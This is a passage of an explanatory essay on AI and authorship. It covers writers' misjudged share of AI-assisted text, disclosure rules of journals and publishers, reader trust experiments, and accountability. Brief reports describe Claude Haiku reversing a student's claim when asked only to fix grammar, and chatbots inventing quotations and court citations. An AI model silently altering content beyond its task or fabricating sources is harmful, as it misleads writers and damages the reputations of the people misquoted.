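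Treuillier and Lalanne conclude that AI can make it harder for people to see how much they contributed. That may be right, but heavy users could also be less accurate without being worse judges, because their share is harder to estimate. A student who typed 95% of her essay can say "I wrote it all" without thinking and be wrong by only five percentage points. If she typed 60%, the same answer is wrong by 40 points, and to do better she would have had to keep track as she wrote.

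Writers can underestimate their share as well as overestimate it. A writer who accepted many suggestions may say the essay is mostly hers because she is thinking of the ideas, which the log doesn't measure.

Writers' impressions of their own share are somewhat informative. In the 302-person essay study by Park and colleagues, the group that used more of the AI's own material also felt less like the authors. But a teacher can't use a difference between group averages to decide whether to believe a particular student. Impressions can also change quickly when people see evidence, as they did for the ten people who studied CoTrace's analysis of their chats.

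### Whether creative professionals understate AI's part

In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues looked for a similar mismatch in 125 interviews with designers, musicians, novelists and other creative professionals about how they used AI. An AI conducted the interviews, which Anthropic published in December 2025. Some interviewees described handing over much of their work and then said things like "I am fully in charge". The researchers suspected self-deception and expected most of the interviewees to underestimate the AI's contribution. They dropped five interviews that didn't fit and tried three methods on the rest.

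The researchers first extracted short subject-verb-object phrases that occurred at least twice and labelled each as human or AI agency. "I make decision" counted as human, while "I use AI" counted as AI, even though its subject is a person. The AI's score was the share of labelled phrases that counted as AI. Most phrases were labelled AI when people explained how they used AI, but most were labelled human when people said who made the creative decisions.

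The researchers then calculated whether each phrase in a larger set was closer in meaning to the human or the AI examples. The pattern was similar, though this method can rate "I use a pencil" and "I use AI" as close in meaning because their wording is so alike.

The interviewer's questions could have produced the same pattern, so neither result is good evidence of self-deception. Somebody asked to explain how AI fits into their work will say "I use AI", even if they rarely use it. If the interviewer then asks who drives the creative decisions, they will talk about decisions.

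For the third method, nine professionals from related fields read the interviews without the part about who was in charge, and rated the AI's contribution. On average they gave it 32 out of 100 for developing the ideas and 24 for authorship. In a quarter of the interviews, the AI got at least 40 for authorship. But only one person judged each field, and the design judge always gave the AI zero for authorship because it can't legally be an author. None of the judges could see the works.

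The interviewees also never gave a number for their own share, so there is no figure to compare with the judges' ratings. An average of 24 for the AI even fits the claim that the person was mostly in charge.

A photographer's client wanted red tape and an embroidered heart added to a picture of a dress. Photoshop's AI made the changes in 15 minutes instead of a couple of hours. The judge gave the AI 90 for both ideas and authorship, while the photographer claimed to drive the creative decisions most of the time. Both may be partly right, since the AI did most of the execution and people decided what the picture should show. CoTrace found the same split between execution and decisions in chats.

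Vintar and colleagues acknowledge that their results only weakly support the hypothesis. Some creative professionals probably understate the AI's part, but these interviews can't show that most do.

### Remembering which ideas came from AI

Long after they finish writing, people often have to say what an AI contributed, for example when a journal asks. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested what 184 people remembered after about a week.

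Participants first thought of five ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and noted each in a few keywords. Then they wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas. They had a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 mini for half the ideas and half the sentences, so they had its help with the idea, the sentence, both or neither. For the AI-assisted ideas, they could paste and trim the chatbot's text but not type their own.

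A week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that they had never worked on. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then answered the same question about the sentence itself. The table shows how often they were right, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
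|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Person | 38% | 79% |
| Person | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

When the AI had helped with an idea but people had written the sentence themselves, they remembered the idea as entirely their own 62% of the time, a higher error rate than random guessing would give. They also credited the AI with 36% of the ideas that they had thought of themselves but the AI had worded.

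People seem to have worked out where an idea came from by asking themselves who wrote the sentence. The test encouraged this because it showed them the sentences again but not the keywords. More than half said they had used clues such as tone, grammar or length. In a further analysis, people remembered the source of an estimated 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised, and guessed the rest. When they guessed, they tended to credit themselves with the ideas and the AI with the sentences.

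When the person had done one step and the AI the other, writers were on average about 80% sure of their judgments about ideas, whether they were right or wrong. They also overestimated their overall accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

The experiment probably made remembering harder than it usually is. Participants produced 40 small ideas in just over an hour, kept switching between working alone and using AI, and mostly didn't expect a memory test. The student who wants to close her town centre to cars is more likely to remember where her thesis came from. She may be less sure about her third argument, especially if it developed over several messages.

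Better models may not solve the problem. If an AI imitates a writer's style well, she can't use differences in style to recognize its text, as many of these participants did.

Zindulka and colleagues suggest keeping the process consistent, because people better remembered what they and the AI had each contributed when it helped with both the ideas and the wording than when it helped with only one. That is reasonable for writers who have only their memory to rely on, but it would be a bad reason to let an AI supply the ideas as well as the wording. A writer who plans her own argument and has an AI word parts of it can keep her notes instead of relying on memory.

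### What makes a text feel like one's own

Writers tend to feel more ownership of a text when they contribute more to it before the AI does. *Who Owns the Text?* cites earlier research in which requiring longer prompts partly offset the loss of felt ownership. The stronger feeling is justified if the longer prompt contains the writer's facts and arguments. A writer who only describes the desired tone at greater length may feel more like the author without having supplied more of the content.

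Thinking of ideas before using AI seems to help too. According to *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin and colleagues found that when writers hadn't first come up with their own ideas, AI help with ideas made them feel less ownership and autonomy and give themselves less credit.

#### Directing the AI or cleaning up after it

In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people about a writing tool for online mental health communities, where volunteers reply to others in distress. The tool can draft a whole reply or suggest separate changes to one the volunteer has written. Participants tried both options on real posts.

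One participant described the work as "about a 50-50 effort" and felt most secure about ownership when they wrote a reply first and then asked the AI to improve it. Two others felt that they were cleaning up the AI's text instead of collaborating. One of them said it might have been better if the AI had tidied what they had written. Another participant didn't regard an AI reply as their own, however good it was, and said that using one "feels like I'm cheating the system".

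Kim, Gong and colleagues conclude that people's sense of ownership depended more on who supplied the intention behind the reply and directed the revision than on how much text the AI wrote. The interviews make this plausible, but the researchers didn't compare people's sense of ownership with a measured share of the text. A person who writes first usually also writes more, so to separate the two effects, an experiment would have to vary who writes first while keeping the person's share of the text the same.

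The distinction is still useful. If the head teacher writes three blunt sentences about the cancelled trip and asks for a kinder version, she can check each change against what she meant. If she starts from the AI's letter, she has to work out whether she agrees with it, and may never decide what she would have said herself. Another difference is that two participants said they would have drawn on their own lives to relate to the person in distress, which the tool couldn't do for them.

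#### Personalised suggestions

Personalisation can raise writers' sense of ownership while lowering their share of the text. In *Who Owns the Text?*, participants wrote an email alone, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach. Compared with the email, ownership on a seven-point scale was about 1 point lower for the proposal and about 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. The tasks may explain some of this, since people may feel more attached to an email than to a business proposal whether or not they use AI.

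The comparison between personalised and ordinary suggestions is less confounded, because both groups did the same tasks. Half the participants got suggestions adapted to a short sample of their earlier writing. They felt about 0.43 points more ownership than the others, but the AI's share of their text was about five percentage points higher. Feeling more ownership is therefore not evidence of having contributed more. Text that sounds like the writer may feel like her own even when she wrote less of it.

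Other kinds of personalisation have had different effects. People whose AI drafted text from passages they had highlighted while reading relied on it more, felt less ownership and gave themselves less credit, so their feelings at least changed in the same direction as their contribution. The difference may be because the highlights determined the content of the suggestions, while the writing sample affected only their style.

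Draxler and colleagues found no effect on ownership when they trained GPT-3 on participants' own writing. But they had only 15 people in each group, and their analysis favoured "no difference" by little more than two to one.

#### Editors designed to protect authorship

The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* was designed to keep the writer in charge. It offered help only on request, at most one sentence at a time, and showed suggestions in grey so that writers could see what came from the AI while deciding whether to accept it. The researchers recommend these features, along with matching the writer's voice and using a coach like Emma to keep the audience in mind.

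So far, only matching the writer's voice has good experimental support. The AI-assisted participants all had the grey text, the short suggestions and the control over timing, but they still reported less ownership than when they wrote alone. The loss might have been greater without these features, but the study didn't include an ordinary editor for comparison. Emma didn't prevent the loss either.

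The grey text also turned black once the writer accepted it. This kept the page clean but removed the label that a writer would need a week later. Zindulka and colleagues recommend revision histories that mark which passages came from an AI. They point to HaLLMark, a system by Hoque and colleagues that records the writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. Such a tool would make a writer's account of who wrote what more accurate, whether or not it made the text feel more like hers.

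### What "mostly mine" is worth as evidence

Suppose a student writes every sentence of an essay that makes ten points. She thought of five and got the other five from an AI. At the rates in the memory experiment, a week later she would claim nearly all of her own five and about three of the AI's, and so believe that about eight of the ten were hers.

The same rates show why her statement tells a teacher so little:

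| Points the student thought of | Points she would claim a week later |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | About 7 |
| 5 of 10 | About 8 |
| 8 of 10 | About 9 |

All three students would say "mostly mine", and the first would be wrong. People may remember the main points of an essay better than one-sentence ideas, so the claims of real students could differ more. The example also assumes that everybody is trying to be accurate, but a student who wants a good grade has a reason to resolve her doubts in her own favour.

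The phrase is also vague. Zach, the accounting professor, could truthfully have said that his article was mostly his or mostly Claude's, depending on whether he counted the changes or the words. A writer should say whether she means the ideas, the wording or the decisions, and support her claim with her notes and the saved chat. If she records where each main point came from on the day she adds it, she won't have to work it out later from the style of her sentences.

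A record also protects people who used little or no AI. Participants in the PeerPen interviews expected that if such tools became common, readers would doubt even replies that a person had written alone. A writer's claim to have written a reply alone doesn't prove much by itself, but dated notes and earlier drafts make it easier to believe.

If a student's account doesn't match her chat log, the teacher should ask her about the difference before assuming she lied. The log may show that the AI suggested an argument she sincerely remembers as her own. Or she may have thought of the argument before she opened the chat, which only her earlier notes can show.

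## Crediting and disclosing AI's part

A writer who has kept notes and a chat log knows roughly what the AI contributed, but she still has to decide whether to tell her readers. If her school, employer or journal has a rule, she should follow it. Otherwise, she can ask whether readers would judge or use the text differently if they knew. Parents reading about a cancelled trip need the right refund date and probably don't care who chose the words. But a teacher reading an essay to see how a student reasons needs to know if an AI supplied two of the essay's three arguments.

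### How much credit people would give an AI

In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing something for work with a partner. The partner was an AI system for 77 of them and a human colleague for the other 78. For each of 17 possible contributions, participants chose how to share authorship on a scale from −3 (the partner gets no credit) through 0 (equal authorship) to 3 (the partner is the sole author).

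| The partner's contribution | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 (no credit) | −2.15 (acknowledgment) |
| Revises tone and style | −1.83 (acknowledgment) | −1.45 (secondary author) |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 (secondary author) | −0.79 (secondary author) |
| Turns the person's notes into a text | −0.04 (equal author) | 0.17 (equal author) |
| Writes about half the text | −0.67 (secondary author) | −0.16 (equal author) |
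| Writes the whole text when asked | 2.05 (main author) | 2.70 (sole author) |
| Writes the whole text unasked | 2.48 (main author) | 2.04 (main author) |

On average, people thought correcting spelling and grammar was the only AI contribution that needed no mention. They gave AI more credit for changing content than for changing form, and more for larger amounts of text.

Surprisingly, people gave more credit to an AI that turned someone's notes into a text than to one that added new ideas. They may have pictured the first AI writing every sentence and the second adding a point or two to a nearly finished draft. They also disagreed more about how much credit the first AI deserved, so its average rating of "equal author" covers a wide range of opinions.

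Participants gave the AI significantly less credit than a human colleague for 11 of the 17 contributions, by 0.3 to 0.7 points, and significantly more for none. The difference was not significant for new ideas or for turning notes into a text. Who took the initiative also affected credit more for an AI than for a human. The AI got more credit for writing a complete text unasked than for writing one on request. One participant reasoned that "without my drive in the process, the AI would not have written this article".

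Others saw the AI as a tool, or pointed out that a person decides what to publish. One wondered how a reader with a question would contact an AI. Giving the AI less credit may be fair, because someone who chooses a model and writes a detailed prompt has done work they might not have to do for a colleague.

The participants, nearly a third of whom developed, designed or studied generative AI in their jobs, judged imaginary contributions one at a time. People may also be less generous with credit when their own name is on a real text. According to He and colleagues, 13 of the 30 participants (43%) in the first postcard study by Draxler and colleagues thought disclosing AI's contribution should be mandatory. No more than seven people named the AI on any one kind of postcard, so at least six of those 13 left it out on each kind.

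### Why journals refuse AI authors but ask for disclosure

The people in the survey were willing to make an AI a secondary or even main author, but the main bodies in scholarly publishing are not. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires an author to have contributed substantially to the research, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for the work. An LLM could do much of the research and drafting, but ICMJE rules out chatbots as authors because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

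The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, also gives legal reasons. It says an AI is not a legal entity, so it can't manage copyright or declare whether it has a conflict of interest.

Both bodies still want authors to disclose their use of AI. The byline only shows who is responsible for the paper, so readers need the disclosure to learn how it was produced. If they know that an LLM summarised the earlier research, for example, they have a reason to check whether the references exist.

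ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* asks authors to name the tool and say what they used it for, both in the cover letter and in the paper itself. In the paper, help with writing belongs in the acknowledgments and help with data analysis in the methods section. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that editors may treat failure to disclose as misconduct in some circumstances. The committee gave AI its own section in its recommendations only in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026).

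#### Whether language editing counts

The rules differ most on language editing. In *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, ICMJE calls spelling and grammar correction generally acceptable but still wants authors to disclose whether and how they used AI. COPE's short statement has no exemption for language editing.

Springer Nature's earlier policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, did not require authors to declare "AI assisted copy editing". In its current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, the publisher says they should. It also asks for tool versions, dates of use, prompts and the extent of the AI's contribution, which is far more than most writers could reconstruct without a log.

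Elsevier, another large publisher, updated its rules in August 2026. According to Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, authors needn't declare basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation, but they should disclose substantive changes to sentence structure, organisation or content. The survey participants made a similar distinction.

Elsevier's rule is reasonable, but authors can apply it correctly only if they check what the AI changed. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked Claude Haiku to correct the grammar of a student's essay, it reversed one of her claims. An author in that position might honestly believe she had used AI only for grammar. Springer Nature's rule avoids this problem, but readers will see many statements about trivial corrections and may start ignoring them.

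Language editing probably accounts for a large share of all disclosures. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a blog summary of two research letters, reports that 3.3 to 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI in papers submitted to medical journals. The true rate of use is likely higher. At the JAMA Network journals, authors most often disclosed using AI to correct or refine language (68%).

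### A mathematics paper signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a paper credited to one of its internal Claude models. The paper solves the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one containing only zero. It does so by constructing an operator that has no such subspace. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the work and improved its presentation.

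Less than two weeks earlier, the same company's AI had received a much smaller credit. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited another result to a mathematician at Anthropic, who reached it "with the help of" Claude. The two credits may accurately reflect different amounts of human work.

Under the usual rules, a journal couldn't publish the December paper with its present byline. The American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the society has adopted COPE's position. *Springer Nature journal policies*, a summary from August 2026, lists assigning authorship to an AI among the uses the publisher doesn't permit, alongside fabricating data.

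But listing the researchers instead of Claude would also be awkward. If they only confirmed the argument and improved the presentation, they might not meet ICMJE's first condition, a substantial contribution to the research. ICMJE writes its rules for medical journals, but the same difficulty arises elsewhere. A strict reading could leave the paper with no eligible author, and could also encourage people to exaggerate their part in a discovery so that somebody qualifies.

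The usual rules work well when the people who deserve credit for a result can also take responsibility for it. Here, the model did most of the intellectual work, but only people can take responsibility for the result. The byline could list the people who vouch for the paper, and the journal could state prominently that the model found the argument. Readers would then know whom to contact and would not be misled about who made the discovery.

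Early coverage has focused on the proof, not the byline. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-readable version and ran it successfully through three proof checkers, but none of the four questions in its audit concerned authorship. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, also emphasised the successful machine check and the coming response from mathematicians. Readers don't have to trust an author's reasoning once a machine has checked the proof, but someone still has to respond if, for example, a mathematician complains that the paper fails to credit earlier work.

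### What a useful statement contains

Most writers who disclose AI use are not naming an author and only need a sentence or two. Suppose the student whose AI supplied her thesis writes, "I used AI to help with this essay." This is true, but it would be equally true if the AI had corrected two commas or written every paragraph. She could instead write:

> The AI suggested the thesis and the arguments about air quality and bus delays. I wrote the essay myself, except for about 60 words that I accepted from the AI. I checked the air-quality figure in the council's report but have not checked the claim about buses.

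The teacher now knows that the essay is better evidence of the student's prose than of her ideas. The teacher also knows which claim to check first and can compare the statement with the chat log, which would be pointless with the vaguer statement.

Many journals offer a template that falls between the two. In *Declaration of Generative AI in Scientific Writing*, authors fill in the name of the tool and their reason for using it. The rest is fixed wording in which they declare that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed" and take full responsibility. Readers learn little from this wording about how carefully the authors checked the text, because an author who glanced at it and decided that it needed no editing could sign the same statement.

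Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (November 2026) give a more specific statement in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, a study of how people identify AI-generated writing. Just before their references, they report that one of the eight authors used no generative AI at any stage. The others used Writefull for grammar, spelling and copyediting, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Microsoft's Copilot for tasks that included formatting, finding gaps in their sources and help with code for exploratory charts. They add that no analysis, finding or claim originated with an AI tool, and that the authors wrote all the text and designed, reviewed and ran all the code.

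A reader can learn a good deal from this, including what the AI did not do, but it still has gaps. The authors introduce the tasks with "such as", so the list may be incomplete, and they mention checks only for the code. Their assurance that no claim came from an AI is also hard to verify, even for them, since people often remember an AI's ideas as their own. An AI that finds a gap in someone's sources may well influence what they argue next. The assurance would have been more convincing if the authors had briefly explained how they kept track of the AI's influence on their claims.

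He and colleagues propose a shorter format, modelled on the licences that let people share creative work. The writer selects the model, the kind of contribution, the proportion of AI text, whether the AI acted on request and whether a person reviewed the result. A tool then turns these choices into a code and a plain-language explanation. Such codes would be easy to compare across thousands of documents, but marking a text "reviewed" wouldn't show whether anyone had checked the references. The format was only a mock-up in the 2025 paper, so the survey doesn't show whether readers would understand it.

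### How readers react

Springer Nature tells authors in its guidance that disclosure builds trust, but the experimental evidence is less encouraging. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, describe a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with profiles of Airbnb hosts. People had written all the profiles, but participants trusted hosts less when a label said they had used an AI writing assistant. Trust fell only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, not when they thought AI had written all of them.

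A larger experiment by Li and Yang in 2024 found no such penalty. Putting AI labels on both AI-generated misinformation and real content by people had no significant effect on how accurate or credible readers found it. The results may differ because an Airbnb guest has to trust the host as a person, while someone reading a news item mainly wants to know whether it is true. If so, disclosure could do more harm in a job application than in a product manual.

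#### The LinkedIn result

Joos and colleagues tested whether undisclosed AI editing affects trust. They took six LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma3:4b, a much smaller model, revise them using four prompts. The 214 participants each rated one original and three revised posts. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses that the revised posts would seem more trustworthy and more transparent.

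The results supported neither hypothesis. On a five-point scale, the revised posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness and 0.013 higher for transparency, and neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than about 0.14 points in either direction. But the experiment used only six posts, so it can't establish that the same is true of other kinds of writing.

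Because the posts had no labels, this result shows only that undisclosed AI editing did no detectable harm to readers' trust, not that disclosing AI use is harmless.

When asked directly, participants identified 43% of the revised posts as AI-altered and wrongly suspected 22% of the originals. They flagged revised posts slightly more often when the model had been told not to sound like AI (45%) than when it had only been asked to refine them (39%).

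Readers were no better at noticing when the AI had added something. One prompt had the model insert an idea that the author hadn't mentioned, and the resulting posts scored over 0.2 points higher for both trustworthiness and transparency than posts the AI had only refined. The extra detail may have made the author seem more open, although the author had neither supplied nor checked it. A reader's impression that a post is transparent therefore can't replace a statement of how it was written.

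#### Suspicion without disclosure

Writers who don't say whether they used AI can be suspected of it even if they didn't. Morgenstern and colleagues examined 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they believed contained AI text, and asked students in Vermont what makes writing seem AI-generated. The students mentioned neutral, unemotional prose, while the Wikipedia editors objected to an enthusiastic, promotional tone. Both groups seem to suspect text that doesn't suit the setting they are used to. The study didn't check whether the suspicions were correct, but an unemotional text message or an enthusiastic encyclopedia entry could raise suspicion even if a person wrote it.

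### The incentive to stay silent

If disclosing AI help lowers trust and readers rarely detect that help by themselves, a writer who cares only about her reputation has a reason to say nothing. Let *d* be the trust she loses by disclosing, *k* the trust she loses if readers discover that she concealed the help, and *q* the probability that they do. She loses less trust on average by staying silent whenever *d* is greater than *q* × *k*. For example, if she would lose ten times as much trust by being found out as by disclosing, silence is still better for her reputation as long as the chance of discovery is below 10%.

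Journals can increase *k* by treating concealment as misconduct, but this does little if *q* is close to zero. ICMJE warns editors that authors may not admit to using AI even when asked. A teacher who collects notes and chat logs can raise *q* more easily, though a student can still leave a second chatbot out of the log.

Vague statements make the incentive worse. If "I used AI" can mean either a grammar check or a complete draft, readers may assume that AI wrote the whole draft and penalize a writer who only checked her grammar. A specific statement lets her show how little help she had. Specific statements might therefore reduce the penalty for light users and increase it for heavy ones, but none of these experiments compared them with vague ones.

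### Whether disclosure should be compulsory

The best argument for a compulsory rule is that readers can't otherwise tell whether a writer used AI, since the LinkedIn participants did little better than guess. A rule could also reduce the disadvantage for honest writers. The Airbnb penalty depended on readers comparing labelled profiles with apparently human ones, so it may shrink once nearly everybody discloses. But readers will keep making that comparison where many writers still use no AI.

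He and colleagues also suggest that writers who have to explain how they used AI might stop to think, and so catch errors they would otherwise have missed. This is plausible when writers must state what they checked, but less likely when they only tick a box, as police officers in the United States do when they use Draft One, an AI tool for writing reports.

The main argument against mandatory disclosure is that nobody can enforce it consistently. Honest writers bear any penalty for disclosing AI use, while dishonest ones say nothing and appear to have worked alone. The burden may fall especially on people writing in a second language, whom ICMJE singles out as likely to benefit from AI. They have more reason to use it for corrections, so they would have to disclose it more often under a rule that didn't exempt corrections.

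A compulsory rule therefore makes most sense where readers rely on the writer's own reasoning, as in coursework, or on evidence they can't easily check, as in research. The rule should require writers to say which ideas, analyses or passages came from the AI and how they checked them. It could exempt spelling and grammar corrections, provided that writers compare the corrected text with their own, because disclosing such corrections tells readers almost nothing. For a routine letter like the one about the school trip, a compulsory statement would add work without helping parents decide anything.

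## Who answers for the text and who owns it in law

A writer who discloses exactly what an AI contributed still has to answer for anything false in the text. Her disclosure also doesn't settle who owns the text, which depends on copyright law.

### Why an AI can't answer for a text

Someone who answers for a text has to explain it when asked, correct its mistakes and accept a penalty if it does harm. A current LLM can produce much of the explanation and draft the correction, but nobody can fine it, sue it or take away its licence to practise. A better model would explain the text more accurately but be no easier to penalise, so this argument against AI authorship doesn't weaken as models improve.

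Journals refuse AI authors mainly because an AI can't be held accountable for a paper. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, point out that an LLM could approve the final version in some form, but its approval wouldn't make it accountable for the paper as a researcher's does.

The argument shows who has to sign a text, but not who made it. A newspaper's publisher may have to pay damages for a false article the publisher didn't write, but we don't call the publisher its author. A pamphleteer whom nobody can trace never answers for the pamphlet but still wrote it. Accountability therefore works better as a condition for signing a text than as an explanation of where the text came from.

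### Less credit but the same blame

Porsdam Mann and colleagues also argue that using an LLM affects credit and blame differently. A person has to put in effort, show some talent or make a sacrifice to deserve credit for something good, but carelessness is enough to deserve blame for something bad. Someone who publishes an LLM's text after a quick look has therefore done little to earn credit if it is useful, but enough to earn blame if it is harmful. They conclude that people "may deserve less credit" for good results, while others can justifiably hold them responsible for bad ones.

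Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether the public judges this way. In 2023, 1,802 people in four countries read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin had written the post without an LLM, with an ordinary one, or with one trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table shows how the ratings for each type of LLM differed from the ratings when Robin used none.

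| Country | Credit, ordinary LLM | Credit, personalised LLM | Blame, ordinary LLM | Blame, personalised LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The fourth country, Singapore, is missing because a programming error spoiled the data from people who read about Robin writing without an LLM.

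Using an ordinary LLM reduced Robin's credit in all three countries but didn't reduce the blame in any of them. British participants even blamed Robin more for using an LLM, which the researchers hadn't expected and can't explain. Participants in all three countries also gave more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one, but this is weaker evidence because they did so even when Robin used no LLM, and Earp and colleagues warn that the two scales may not be comparable.

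Robin did not lose a significant amount of credit for using the personalised LLM, apparently because people counted Robin's earlier writing as part of the work. That is generous, since Robin did no more work on this post than when using the ordinary LLM. Personalised suggestions can also make writers feel more ownership of a text while they write less of it, so readers and writers may both overestimate the writer's share.

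One objection is that the asymmetry depends on carelessness, not on AI. A writer who spends a week directing an LLM, rejecting drafts and checking sources has shown effort and skill, so by the researchers' standard she deserves credit. If she misses an error that no reasonable check would have caught, she wasn't negligent and deserves little blame. The experiment didn't test whether the public would agree, because Robin only ever skimmed the post.

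### The comparison with ghostwriting

People put their names to other people's words long before LLMs existed. A company director who publishes a ghostwritten memoir has to answer for a false story in it, even if the ghostwriter chose every word. One participant in the Robin experiment reasoned, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." On this view, AI raises no new problem about responsibility.

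But a ghostwriter is a second person who can answer for the text. She can later say where she found a quotation, and her contract can make her liable for mistakes. An LLM may flag a doubtful claim, but it can't enter into a contract or share the consequences. The director who replaces a good ghostwriter with an LLM therefore takes on the ghostwriter's share of the responsibility and has more to check.

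The comparison with ghostwriting also does little to settle who may take credit for a text. People listening to a minister's speech expect that a speechwriter helped, so the minister deceives nobody by reading it out. A teacher marking an essay expects the student to have written it, so a student who paid a human ghostwriter would be cheating too. Ghostwriting shows that someone can answer for words she didn't write, but whether she may present them as her own depends on what her readers assume about who wrote them.

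### Invented quotations in a book about truth

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth, came out on 12 May 2026. Five days later, The New York Times asked him about quotations that looked false or misattributed, and the next evening he confirmed they came from AI errors. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who studies emotion, said the words attributed to her misrepresented her views. Other errors were smaller. A remark Meredith Broussard had made in an interview appeared as a quotation from her book. A quotation from Lee McIntyre contained several invented words, though he said it didn't distort his views.

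Rosenbaum had disclosed his use of ChatGPT and Claude in his acknowledgments. He said he had marked the information that came from AI in his notes and sent those claims to a fact-checker. He told the Times that his disclosure didn't excuse the errors, took full responsibility and promised corrections. In later interviews he put more of the blame on the chatbots. Although they may well have caused the errors, they couldn't take responsibility for them by apologising to Barrett or correcting the next edition.

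The case shows that accountability can fail even when a writer discloses AI use and has someone check the facts. Kyle Orland of Ars Technica pointed out that fact-checkers usually assume a writer has copied quotations word for word. That assumption is no longer safe when the research was done with AI. The quotations could have been checked, since Wired said it had verified every one in the excerpt it published. A quotation from an AI is nearly always worth checking, because finding the original usually takes minutes and a false one can damage a real person's reputation.

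People could hold Rosenbaum responsible for these errors without knowing how much of the book AI had written. He has said that he didn't use AI to write the book itself, and if so, the vast majority of the wording was his.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have made the same mistake many times, and courts record it publicly. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented, usually citations of cases that don't exist. Vaquill (2026), a software vendor, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. In April, Charlotin had listed 1,352 cases.

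The database grew by 832 cases in about six months. More lawyers may be using AI, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented citations, so the increase doesn't show that lawyers are becoming more careless. The database also doesn't measure how common the problem is, because it leaves out errors that nobody noticed and doesn't count the AI-assisted filings that were correct. It includes some cases in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

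Some penalties are mild. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, ordered three hours of training and wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse". The judge still granted part of what the lawyer asked for. Damien Charlotin, the French lawyer who runs the database, told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they were right about the case. A lawyer can therefore be at fault for a filing even when its conclusion is correct.

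Other courts have been much harsher:

- A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
- In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that three filings contained false cases or rulings.
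- A Florida appeals court found at least 46 AI errors in one lawyer's filings. It fined him and referred him to the state bar, which disciplines lawyers, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.
- New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, as described in The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

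These errors also harm people who had no part in them. A client may lose a case over a filing she never read. Judge Linda Kevins of New York, whom AFP quotes, pointed out that invented rulings waste the other side's money and may damage the reputation of the judges they name.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated citations. The local counsel probably hadn't introduced the errors, since he said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for them anyway. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. So the judge held all three lawyers to the rules but based the penalties on how much each was at fault.

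Output from specialist tools still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that legal research systems that look up documents before answering produced false or unsupported output at rates of 17 to 33%. Newer systems may do better. The library also mentions a change to court rules that requires lawyers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Knowing what lawyers checked is more useful to a court than knowing who or what drafted each sentence.

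### Testing whether authors understand their paper

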